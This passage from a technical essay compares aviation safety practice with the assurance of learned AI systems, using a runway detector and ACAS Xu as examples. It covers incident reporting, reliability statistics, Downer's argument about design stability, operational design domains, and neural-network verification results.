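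The records may also be spread over several companies. One might label the images, another train the network and a third install it before an airline flies the aircraft. The National Academies' 2024 study reports that workers had to remove critical door plug bolts on the Boeing 737 MAX 9 to repair a part that had arrived damaged from a supplier, and that knowledge about refitting the bolts was lost between the companies. The study's committee recommends that the FAA require organisations to record safety information at each stage for whoever works with the aircraft later. For a learned component, this should include the training data and the reasons for choosing them, because investigators may need to know whether the developers overlooked snow or left it out on purpose.

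### How AI could change what crews report

People who report problems today may behave differently once they work alongside AI. Kirwan (2024) looked at this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, using a questionnaire from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. Its 48 questions cover matters such as managers' commitment to safety and whether staff report incidents. European air traffic providers have used the questionnaire for nearly two decades.

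Kirwan was interested in assistants that could take the initiative or act on their own. Aviation did not yet have any users to survey, so an expert in safety culture went through the questions and judged how such an assistant might affect the answers. Two other experts reviewed the judgements independently, and the three then met to settle them. They expected the largest effects on colleagues' commitment to safety, the handling of risk, and just culture and reporting. They expected little effect on managers' commitment.

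The effects could be good or bad. If an assistant seemed to handle safety flawlessly, crews might stop seeing safety as their own job. They might also become less candid. A pilot who overrode the assistant and turned out to be wrong might not want to admit having considered its advice, because the admission could cause trouble in court. Kirwan therefore wants just culture to protect honest decisions about whether to follow an AI's advice, using legally sound arguments.

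An assistant could record the events before an incident and prepare a factual account, and the crew would add their own explanation. It could also show where normal practice differs from official procedure, sometimes because the procedure is unworkable. Kirwan warns managers not to let assistants inform on staff. If crews expected the recordings to be used against them, they might avoid the assistant or say less in front of it.

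The study relied on three experts imagining future equipment, so it cannot show how large these effects will be, and Kirwan calls the results speculative. He planned a second survey of about 50 pilots and controllers, who would first work with prototype assistants in simulators. Until there is such evidence, the study is most useful as a list of things to watch for when an airline introduces AI.

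### Reporting by AI companies and their users

Higgins proposes a button on every AI interface that would send reports of unsafe or invented answers to the company and to a shared body modelled on CAST. The button would be easy to build, but the reports would differ from those ASRS receives, because a pilot who lands on a taxiway soon knows that something has gone wrong, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may have no way of knowing that the answer is false.

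There could also be too many reports to read. ASRS received about 408 per working day in 2023. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would generate 10,000 reports a day if users reported one conversation in 10,000. Software would have to sort them, probably with the help of another learned model, which might overlook the unfamiliar cases that matter most.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and a 2025 California law requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These duties resemble an airline's obligation to notify the authorities of an accident more than ASRS, which gives individuals a reason to volunteer information about mistakes that caused no harm. An employee who notices a worrying test result may still have to rely on the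 employer to decide whether it counts as an incident.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may also deter AI developers from sharing safety information or testing models together, even when doing so would clearly be beneficial. He explores how US policy could allow such cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. Competitors in aviation do share safety data, although Kirwan notes that companies still withhold much of the industry's data for commercial reasons.

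Independent investigators would need access that many AI companies do not currently give. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability after harm. An aircraft manufacturer has shown the regulator its requirements, tests and approved design before an accident happens. Unless an AI developer keeps comparable records and must hand them over, investigators will depend on the company's own account of what its model did.

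## The view that aviation's record rests on conditions learning systems lack

Accident reports are valuable in aviation partly because the next aeroplane will be much like the last one. John Downer, who works in science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, thinks this similarity explains much of the industry's safety record. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) argues that tests and models alone cannot show a complex machine to be as reliable as an airliner, and that airliners became so reliable because manufacturers kept to very similar designs for decades and learned from their failures. If he is right, developers of learned systems could copy aviation's procedures faithfully and still not match its safety record.

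### What a clean record proves

Part of the argument is the limit on testing that applied to the runway detector's error-free approaches, which works the same way for hours of operation. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% limit:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

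Zero failures in T hours therefore support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/T. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/T. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were above the 3/T limit, a run without failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the system is safe.

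The table applies this rule to the ceilings for aircraft failure conditions. The last column assumes a fleet of a thousand aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 9 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 10 years |
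| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Even if the fleet flew for thirty years without a catastrophe, its 90 million flight hours would support a claim of no better than about one catastrophe per 30 million hours. The fleet would be retired before it had flown enough hours to show that it was safe enough to approve.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered two possible ways around the limit. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, then extend the curve to the target rate. Butler and Finelli found that this still requires too much testing. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and check the versions against one another. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives a very small number, but that number is valid only if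 the versions fail independently, which is the same assumption that nobody can validate for a network and its guard.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also wrote about the limit in 1993. A Bayesian calculation shows it in terms of how long the system will keep running. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible will conclude, after T hours without a failure, that the chance of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). After 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, the chance of no failure in the fleet's 90 million hours would be about one in 9,000.

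In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Standards have not resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

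These results limit only what engineers can demonstrate. A program may fail less than once in a billion hours even though nobody can prove it beforehand. The statistics don't explain how aviation came to have such reliable machines, which is what Downer tries to explain.

### What tests leave out

The 3/T rule assumes that the tests resemble service. Downer doubts that engineers can ever be sure of this. A safety test has to differ from real use in some ways, or it would be just as dangerous, which is why test flights carry no passengers. Engineers try to reproduce everything else that might affect the result, but the possibilities are unlimited. They can run a second test to check whether the first was realistic, but it will rest on assumptions of its own.

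Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines" toward higher reliability. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand whatever is likely to happen to it in that time, including odd weather and obscure combinations of inputs. Each further factor of ten in reliability brings in conditions that are ten times rarer, and makes engineers more likely to miss an important one.

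In 1988, a large part of the fuselage of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, tore away over Hawaii. Its aluminium had fatigued in a way that depended on manufacturing imperfections, a particular arrangement of rivets and the salty air of the Pacific islands. Neither the designers' experiments nor the tests for the regulator had included that combination, so they did not reveal the problem. Downer (2010) used this case in *Anatomy of a disaster* to propose the term "epistemic accident" for a failure that results from a belief engineers had good reason to hold but which turned out to be false.

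A team developing the runway detector could make the same kind of mistake. If nobody thinks of frozen rivers when collecting the training images, probably nobody will think of them when collecting the test images. A separate test team would help only if its members thought of conditions the developers had missed.

Downer contrasts these accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several familiar faults happen to coincide. Investigators learn little from a normal accident because they already knew that valves stick and warning lights fail, and the same coincidence is unlikely to happen again. They learn more from an epistemic accident, which exposes a specific false belief. The first such accident may be unavoidable, but it will probably recur unless engineers correct the belief.

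### Learning from a design that stays the same

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer treats jetliners as an exception, a technology whose record seems to show a reliability that tests and models cannot guarantee. He attributes this to long experience combined with what he calls "innovative restraint". Over tens of millions of flights, engineers studied failures to learn about designs and tests. Each new airliner was much like its predecessors, so the lessons still applied. Findings about rivets on one type, for example, are useful on the next if it also has a riveted aluminium fuselage.

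Restraint was expensive because manufacturers delayed or gave up new materials and technologies that promised large commercial advantages. Downer doubts that regulators could have forced them to do so. A rule can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but nobody can define "light modification" precisely enough to settle every case. Restraint therefore depended largely on the judgement of managers at a few companies, who had to justify costly choices without figures to show they were worthwhile.

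Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, describe a more usual explanation from other writers, who credit the industry's emphasis on compliance and certification, combined with redundant equipment. Aviation did all of these things at once, so its record cannot show how much each contributed. The overheating of Boeing's new lithium-ion batteries fits Downer's account, since a departure from familiar technology produced a fault that the approval process had missed. Software is harder for his account to explain, because it was also a large departure when it first entered aircraft, yet the assumption that disciplined development would control its errors has held up fairly well.

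Downer himself considers analysis and oversight vital, but thinks they cannot achieve the reliability that airliners need on their own. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that restraint explains everything. Disciplined development probably removes most of the errors that engineers know how to look for, but the 1988 accident shows that others can stay hidden for years in a carefully tested aeroplane.

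### One landing in a thousand

Distribution shift turns Downer's general problem into one that engineers can put numbers on. Suppose the runway detector guides automatic landings. In conditions like those in its training data, it fails on one landing in a million. In other conditions, it fails on one in 100, but only one landing in 1,000 takes place in them. Its overall failure rate is

0.999 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/100 ≈ 11 in a million.

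About ten of every eleven failures happen in the rare conditions.

If the manufacturer completes three million landings in familiar conditions without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in those conditions is no more than about one in a million. That conclusion would be correct, but the true rate in service would still be about 11 in a million. Making the network ten times as reliable in familiar conditions would reduce the overall rate only to about 10 in a million. A generalisation bound has the same limitation as the test result, because it too applies only to conditions like those of the test.

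The flaw is in how the landings were chosen, not how many there were. Three million landings drawn at random from actual service would include about 3,000 in the rare conditions, and about 30 of those would fail. Testers who knew which conditions to try would need only 300 landings in them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But someone has to think of the conditions first, and engineers who had thought of them could have put them in the training data.

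Landings in regular service would eventually provide the random sample. A fleet making 10,000 automatic landings a day would have a failure about every nine days. Engineers would learn about the rare conditions quickly, but possibly through several crashes.

The result depends heavily on how often the rare conditions occur. If an airline moved the aircraft to a region where they affected one landing in 100, the overall rate would rise to about 101 in a million, even though the detector had not changed. Engineers would have to check whether years of good service in one region applied to another.

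### The conditions compared

The conditions under which airliners became safe apply to some learned systems much more than to others. A frozen detector on an airliner would share most of them, while a general-purpose model, such as one that answers questions and writes programs for the public, would share few.

| Condition | Airliner | Frozen runway detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
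| Function | Narrow and written down | Narrow, but learned from images | Whatever users ask for |
| Underlying science | Well-tested physics of flight and materials | Good for the camera and aircraft, weak for what the network recognises | No comparable theory of what it will produce or how people will use it |
| Pace of change | Years to qualify a part, then long service | As slow as the manufacturer and regulator choose | New versions may replace old ones within months |
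| Makers | A few, with similar designs | Suppliers to the same industry | Model developers and the many companies that build on their models |
| Liability | Shared by the manufacturer, airline and crew, who all have assigned duties | Mostly the same, with the data supplier added | Spread over developers, businesses and users, with less settled duties |
| Visibility of failure | Crashes are public | Crashes are public, and pilots can notice many lesser errors | Many users never find out that an answer was wrong |
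| Adversaries | A matter for security, mostly separate from reliability | Someone could tamper with what the camera sees | Some users search for inputs that defeat the safeguards |

Narrow function and slow change matter most to Downer's explanation, because lessons accumulate only if the thing people are learning about stays much the same. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI. One said that aviation manufacturers may spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a component, and then don't want to change it unless something goes badly wrong. The same expert worried that AI suppliers would keep releasing new versions before anyone had assessed how the last one performed in use. Another saw a risk in market pressure. The study is too small to measure how common these views are, but the experts averaged 22 years' experience in aviation.

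Their experience also casts doubt on how much a network can learn from a long service record. Most flight data describe normal operations, so there are few examples of the emergencies in which good advice would matter most. According to one interviewee, AI specialists from other industries sometimes fail to design for rare cases until regulators raise the matter. A consumer product that handles 99.9% of requests well may be excellent, but nearly all the danger from the runway detector in the example above lies in the 0.1% of landings where conditions are unfamiliar.

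Engineers can also draw on physics, not just the record of past flights. Because they know how stress depends on load, they can predict what will happen to an airliner between two weights they have tested, and often a little beyond them. A network that recognises a runway at noon and at dusk may not recognise one in mid-afternoon, so people would need more evidence for the network than for the airliner to claim that it works between tested conditions.

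Adversaries also undermine the record. People who want to misuse a model will change their requests when a developer blocks the old ones, whereas metal does not start cracking differently because engineers have learned to inspect it. If only one ordinary request in 1,000 falls outside the familiar range, and the model fails on one in 100 of those, a thousand ordinary requests would produce about 0.01 failures from outside the range. A thousand requests from a user who has learned to send only requests outside the range would produce about ten. No sample of past use predicts how often someone will send requests chosen because they work.

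Liability and competition affect whether companies learn from accidents. A crash is widely reported and harms the manufacturer and the airline as well as the passengers, so both companies have strong reasons to find the cause. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees disagreed about who should be accountable for a learned component. One would hold its designer responsible, while another thought a human should stay in charge even if the job became mostly supervision.

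If developers compete to release the most capable model, a developer that holds back an improvement until it has years of evidence may lose its customers before the evidence is in. Airlines reduced a similar problem by agreeing not to compete on safety, but that agreement covered sharing safety measures, which was a smaller sacrifice than giving up a new product. A shared incident database would therefore copy one part of aviation's arrangement without the restraint in releasing improvements that, in Downer's view, made the database worth having.

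### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/T rule uses only the test results, whereas Bayesian methods also use what was learned before the test. An assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revises it as results come in. Few assessors could defend a complete distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example of a more limited statement they might be able to justify, that they are 80% confident the rate is below one in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior consistent with such a statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

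Take a conventional program whose design assessors have examined thoroughly enough to be 95% sure that it has no dangerous fault. It then runs for T hours without failing. Let x be the probability that it would have survived those hours if it did have a fault. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will survive another 10T hours as

(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

Nobody knows x, so the assessors set it to about 0.78, the value that makes the result smallest, and get 96%. With no prior knowledge, T/(T + 10T) would give 9%. This gain is why Bloomfield and Rushby can expect ten times as many clean hours as the test lasted. Nearly all of it comes from the examination of the design, since being 95% sure that there was no fault already implied at least a 95% chance of no failure.

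Assessors of the runway detector cannot begin with the same belief, because they know that it makes mistakes. They could instead be confident that its rate of dangerous failures is low. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the rate is below p, one in a billion per hour, and before testing they are confident to degree θ that it is below ε, one in ten billion. The least favourable prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After T clean hours, the odds in favour of the claim are

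θe^(−εT) / ((1 − θ)e^(−pT)).

These odds have to reach 19 to 1, so

T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |

A prior confidence of 50% gives no advantage over the 3/T rule. Assessors who start at 94% are already close to the confidence they want, yet they still need more than twice the hours that the fleet of a thousand aeroplanes would fly in thirty years. The method is more useful for modest claims. If p is one in 100,000 and ε is one in a million, every figure in the table is 10,000 times smaller, and assessors who start at 94% need only about 21,000 hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount if confidence in them is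 already fairly high.

That confidence needs evidence, but test images can support only claims of one error in a few thousand, and nobody can learn the failure rate by reading the network's weights. If engineers examined a simple guard by conventional methods, they could justify much greater confidence that the aircraft will stay on the runway. The reply is therefore more persuasive for a guarded system than for a network alone.

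Bloomfield and Rushby favor building confidence in stages as a fleet grows. They discuss an objection from Philip Koopman, who rejects this approach when it is based only on tests and accumulating experience but accepts it when there is justified confidence at the start. They agree with him that the earliest users bear more risk, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable and later experience lowers the estimate of that risk. They also cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying after a fault appears and the repairs are imperfect.

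All of this assumes that the future will be like the past. A change in the environment, a software update or a new security weakness can break that assumption. Assessors who relied on the detector's record from familiar airports would overestimate how well it works at a snowy one, however carefully they chose their prior.

The records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should carry on or intervene. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. The simple 95% upper limit on the rate of missed dangers would be about one in 17,000 decisions if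 none were, and about one in 5,500 if all four were.

Salako and Muhammad show that incomplete logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts make conservative assumptions about them. Better logs would still leave some cases uncertain. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts cannot tell from the outcome alone whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model of the traffic.

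### Smaller claims for less critical uses

Much of the sceptical case concerns a required rate of one failure in a billion hours, but many uses need far less reliability. For a system whose failure would have minor effects, 3,000 hours without failure would support the required rate. For major effects, it would take 300,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest failure rates of about one in 1,000 for uses that need weak assurance and one in a million for those that need modest assurance. They also mention one in a trillion for risks to humanity's existence, a rate that would take three trillion hours of testing to show.

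Aviation already works this way, and the cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace is an example. As long as a learned component's role stays minor, it doesn't need aviation's full history behind it, and Downer's argument has little force against it.

Whether a system stays advisory may not be up to the designer. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees said that pilots have uncertified systems in the cockpit beside certified ones, and are told not to use them as primary sources of information. According to this expert, many do so anyway because the uncertified systems are more attractive. If pilots came to rely on an advisory runway detector in poor visibility, its mistakes would have more serious effects than the regulator assumed when approving it. The manufacturer would need to monitor how crews used it as well as how often it was right.

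Public opinion can also raise a safety target. US drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about three per ten million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Self-driving cars that were ten times safer would save many lives, but Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that this would be nowhere near good enough. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought that 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. If people insisted on a hundredfold improvement, the target would be about three fatal accidents per billion hours, which is close to the ceiling for catastrophic failures in airliners.

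### Aviation before it had a record

Aviation began without stable designs, pooled data or decades of safe service. Downer reports in *Book Review* that commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The industry developed its methods while its record was still poor. In the United States, confidential reporting to NASA began only in 1976. On this reading, learned systems lack a long record because they are new, and their developers should start building one.

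This is a good answer to anyone who would wait for a safety record before adopting aviation's practices. Reporting, investigation and careful version records are useful from the start, and they are how a safety record is built. It is a weaker answer to Downer, who agrees that aviation became safe by learning but argues that the learning was long and painful and depended on designs that changed slowly.

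Early commercial aviation also exposed few people at a time. Hayes and Skogstad describe early flying as an exotic pastime of the wealthy that only gradually became routine transport. Software can reach millions of users in days, so an unforeseen fault may do widespread harm before investigators understand the first case. Developers can limit the harm by starting with few users, but they then collect evidence more slowly. At 100 landings a day, the runway detector would take about 82 years to complete three million landings.

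A manufacturer could repeat much of aviation's history by installing a frozen detector on a few aircraft, having pilots check its output, and extending its use as evidence accumulates. Its mistakes would do little harm, and the lessons from them would still apply the following year. The developer of a general-purpose model could also begin with a limited release. But if the next version behaves differently and people use it for different things, the developer will have to check which lessons from the earlier version still apply.

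## Can the conditions of use be defined and covered with data?

Learning assurance works only if someone can describe a system's working conditions in advance and gather data from all of them. Pham, at the FAA, admitted that nobody knew how to assure complete data, and Downer doubts that engineers can foresee everything that matters. How far these doubts apply depends largely on whether the network's input is a few numbers or a whole image.

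### Writing an operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) starts as a list of parameters. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort these parameters into three groups: the environment (such as rain or brightness), the operation (such as height and pitch) and the health of the system, including whether it must still work after a sensor fails. Developers give each parameter a range and, where relevant, a distribution showing how often each value occurs. They may also exclude combinations of values that are each acceptable on their own.

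EASA asks for such a description but does not prescribe how to write it. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose a set of tables for writing one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. When they applied their method to a collision-avoidance system, they got a more detailed ODD than other teams had written for the same use. This is progress, but it also shows that competent teams can describe the same conditions differently, and a more detailed list may still be incomplete.

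Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked through the problem for a runway detector. They began with ranges for six parameters of the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and an angle of up to 4 degrees from the centre line. Because a detector can hardly determine which of several runways the aircraft should land on, they allowed only one runway lined up with the aircraft. They also required striped threshold markings and a fully visible runway. Even this narrower ODD, when translated into images, gave "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which nobody can use to plan a dataset. They therefore proposed working out where in the picture a runway could appear and listing the features by which people recognise one.

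They also needed images. Labelling enough real ones would have cost too much, so they used Google Earth Studio. It could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. They later added a flight simulator that removed the need for this restriction. Each restriction makes an ODD easier to cover but can make the detector less useful. For example, the first version of their dataset included only airports with a single runway, but according to *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

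A short ODD for the runway detector might look like this, with values chosen for illustration.

| Parameter | Permitted values | Expected share of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 300 m to 6 km | Every approach covers the whole range |
| Angle from the centre line | Up to 3° on either side | 95% within 1° |
| Height of the sun | At least 5° above the horizon | 10% below 15° |
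| Visibility | At least 5 km | 10% below 8 km |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet or snow-covered | 80%, 17% and 3% |
| Excluded combination | Snow on the runway with visibility below 8 km | Crew switches the detector off |

This ODD includes snow, but it omits a hazard because its table has a row for the runway's surface and none for the taxiway's. Suppose airport staff have ploughed the taxiway but not yet the runway. Every parameter is within its range, yet the dark, cleared taxiway looks more like the runways in the training images than the snow-covered runway does.

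Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if the developers had included another parameter. They also describe a simpler omission: an ODD for take-off has an upper limit of Mach 0.4, and heavy cargo aircraft turn out to exceed that speed in service. Engineers could find this omission by checking recorded speeds against the limit, but they could not find the ploughed taxiway that way because nobody recorded its condition.

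Expected shares can also mislead if they are set for each condition separately. Cappi and colleagues call a dataset representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter's distribution matches the specified one. For the runway ODD, a set of 10,000 images would need 300 with snow and 1,000 with a low sun. It could meet both targets even if all the snowy images showed a high sun, but low sun is more common in winter. If 40% of snowy approaches have a low sun, the set should contain about 120 images with both. Developers therefore have to specify how often conditions occur together.

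That is harder than setting ranges. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call some connections between parameters "almost impossible to define beforehand", for example when they depend on the weather. They propose deriving the ODD from recorded operations instead. Let αᵢ(x), a number between 0 and 1, measure how close a new condition x is to the i-th recorded one. The overall score is

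α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …,

and x counts as inside the ODD if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Two records with a closeness of 0.5 each would give 0.75. The method could pick up the link between snow and low sun without anyone having to describe it. But it works only with the parameters that somebody chose to record, so it would miss the taxiway too.

### Ten billion cells and 95 trillion scenes

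If a network takes five numbers as input and engineers divide the range of each into 100 steps, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, cells to cover. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) timed five-input networks on a desktop computer and found that an answer took 1.6 microseconds on average. At that speed, testing one point in every cell would take about four and a half hours. Proof tools can also cover every value within a cell.

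A scene has many more parameters. Twenty factors with five values each, such as the sun's height and the runway's surface and width, give 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours to generate up to about 30,000 runway images from each of their sources. Even at 2,000 images an hour, one computer would take more than five million years to generate one image of each combination. Each combination also covers a vast number of images. There are 256^3,145,728 possible colour pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a number with more than seven million digits.

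Developers need far fewer images if failures depend on only two or three factors at a time. Twenty factors with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, making 4,750 combinations. If developers choose every value at random, the chance that n images miss a given combination is (24/25)ⁿ. After 300 images, the expected number of missing combinations is about 0.02. About 2,000 images would almost certainly include every combination of three factors.

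One image of snow with low sun shows little about how often the detector fails in those conditions. But 75,000 images would include about 3,000 of each pair of conditions, and 3,000 without an error would put the error rate for that pair below about one in 1,000. Simulators can produce that many images, so the total number of combinations is a weaker objection than it seems. It is harder to establish that simulated images resemble real ones closely enough and that the list of twenty factors is complete.

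### ACAS Xu, where people can list every case

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, shows how much engineers can prove when the inputs are a few numbers. In each encounter, the system uses a table to look up the expected penalty for each of five instructions ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) and chooses the instruction with the lowest. It has five tables, one for each possible previous instruction. Each table covers 10 values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 values for each of two angles, and 12 for each aircraft's speed, which makes nearly 90 million combinations.

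Each table takes up 944 megabytes. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables. The networks take up about 53 kilobytes each, or 2.4 megabytes in total.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used their tool Reluplex to prove properties of some of these networks, including that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every value in the stated ranges. Each hidden unit in the networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the case that applies at every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations. With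 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of cases, but Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

A network can have several proven properties and still be a poor copy of the table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the table gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it required a turn. An average over all cases would hide this weakness, because most encounters need no action.

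The properties may also be wrong. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from 2017 against the original tables, four failed for at least one table. This does not conflict with the proofs by Katz and colleagues, who had verified the properties on only some of the networks. But either the tables contain unwanted behaviour or the properties do not describe what engineers want, and Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as the correct specification.

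Most of these proofs also concern a single instruction from the network, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of them. As the aircraft turns, its position relative to the other aircraft changes and the network gives a new instruction. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop and found encounters in which aircraft following an early prototype's network would collide.

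Christensen and colleagues avoid imperfect copying with a hybrid they call a Safety Net. They run the network on every case in the table and store the cases it gets wrong in a smaller table, which overrides the network during flight. Since every case is known, they can train on all of them, and the network does not have to generalise. In their best designs, the network was right in at least 97% of cases. The horizontal version of the system shrank by almost a factor of 1,000 and the vertical version by more than a factor of ten, and both agreed with the original at every point.

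These were simplified open-source systems. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many cases. The comparison also covers only the grid points, not the values between them. This coverage is enough if the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before consulting the network, as Boniol and colleagues describe for the ACAS Xu tables. An earlier hybrid proved agreement across 304,000 continuous regions, but only for one time value and one pair of speeds. None of these methods shows that the table itself keeps aircraft apart, and a perfect copy of the table would reproduce any fault in it.

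A network may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that shares identical branches. Each diagram gave the same instructions as its table and took up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with at least 65 megabytes for a network with an earlier Safety Net. Networks may keep an advantage when several aircraft intrude at once, because ACAS Xu then has to compare costs, and the diagrams store only the chosen instruction. The diagrams cannot yet handle that case. Still, if engineers know the right answer in every case, they already have a specification, and a conventional program may be able to follow it.

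### Runways the detector has not seen

Nobody has such a table for runway images. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents an open dataset for this task, made up mostly of synthetic images because real ones are scarce. Its successor, by Bougacha and colleagues, covers 260 of the world's busiest airports with about 110,000 images from five sources (three satellite image collections and two flight simulators). About half the airports were kept for testing, so that no runway appeared in both the training and test sets. All the images show clear weather.

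A detector in these studies draws a box around each runway, and the test measures how much the box overlaps with the correct one. Average precision combines missed runways and false detections into a score from 0 to 100. The detector scored 96.7 when a 50% overlap was enough, and its average score over stricter requirements was 69.7. A new airport is therefore a manageable change if the weather is clear and the test images come from the same sources as the training images. But these scores are not failure rates, and 96.7 is far from enough evidence for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

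The researchers also trained detectors on one source at a time. The one trained on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on every other source. All five sources had the same written ODD, with the same kinds of airports, approach angles and weather, but they differed in textures, lighting and three-dimensional detail. This is strong evidence that a detector can meet its requirements throughout a written ODD in one set of images and fail in another, because the ODD leaves out something that affects the network's performance.

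Even the listed parameters were thinly covered. The researchers chose 30 aircraft positions and attitudes per runway, or about 29,400 for 980 runways. Six numbers describe each position and attitude. Dividing the range of each number into five steps gives 15,625 cells, so all the runways together provide fewer than two examples per cell on average. The team drew the values evenly from the permitted ranges, which covers unusual angles better than ordinary flights would but makes the average score a poorer guide to performance in service.

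Developers can improve performance at the edge of an ODD by training slightly beyond it. Of the 8,178 test runways seen from just outside the permitted ranges, a detector trained only on runways inside the ranges found 4,632, while one trained on runways inside and just outside them found 7,808. The extra training provides a useful safety margin for angles and distances, but there is no obvious way to train "slightly beyond" an ODD that leaves out the taxiway's surface.

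In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real photographs, 200 taken by day and 200 at night, from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. No detector had trained on real night images. The scores below are averages over the stricter overlap requirements.

| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real daytime images | 58.6 | 15.2 |
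| 10,000 synthetic images, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic images mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic images, with extra training to treat them alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

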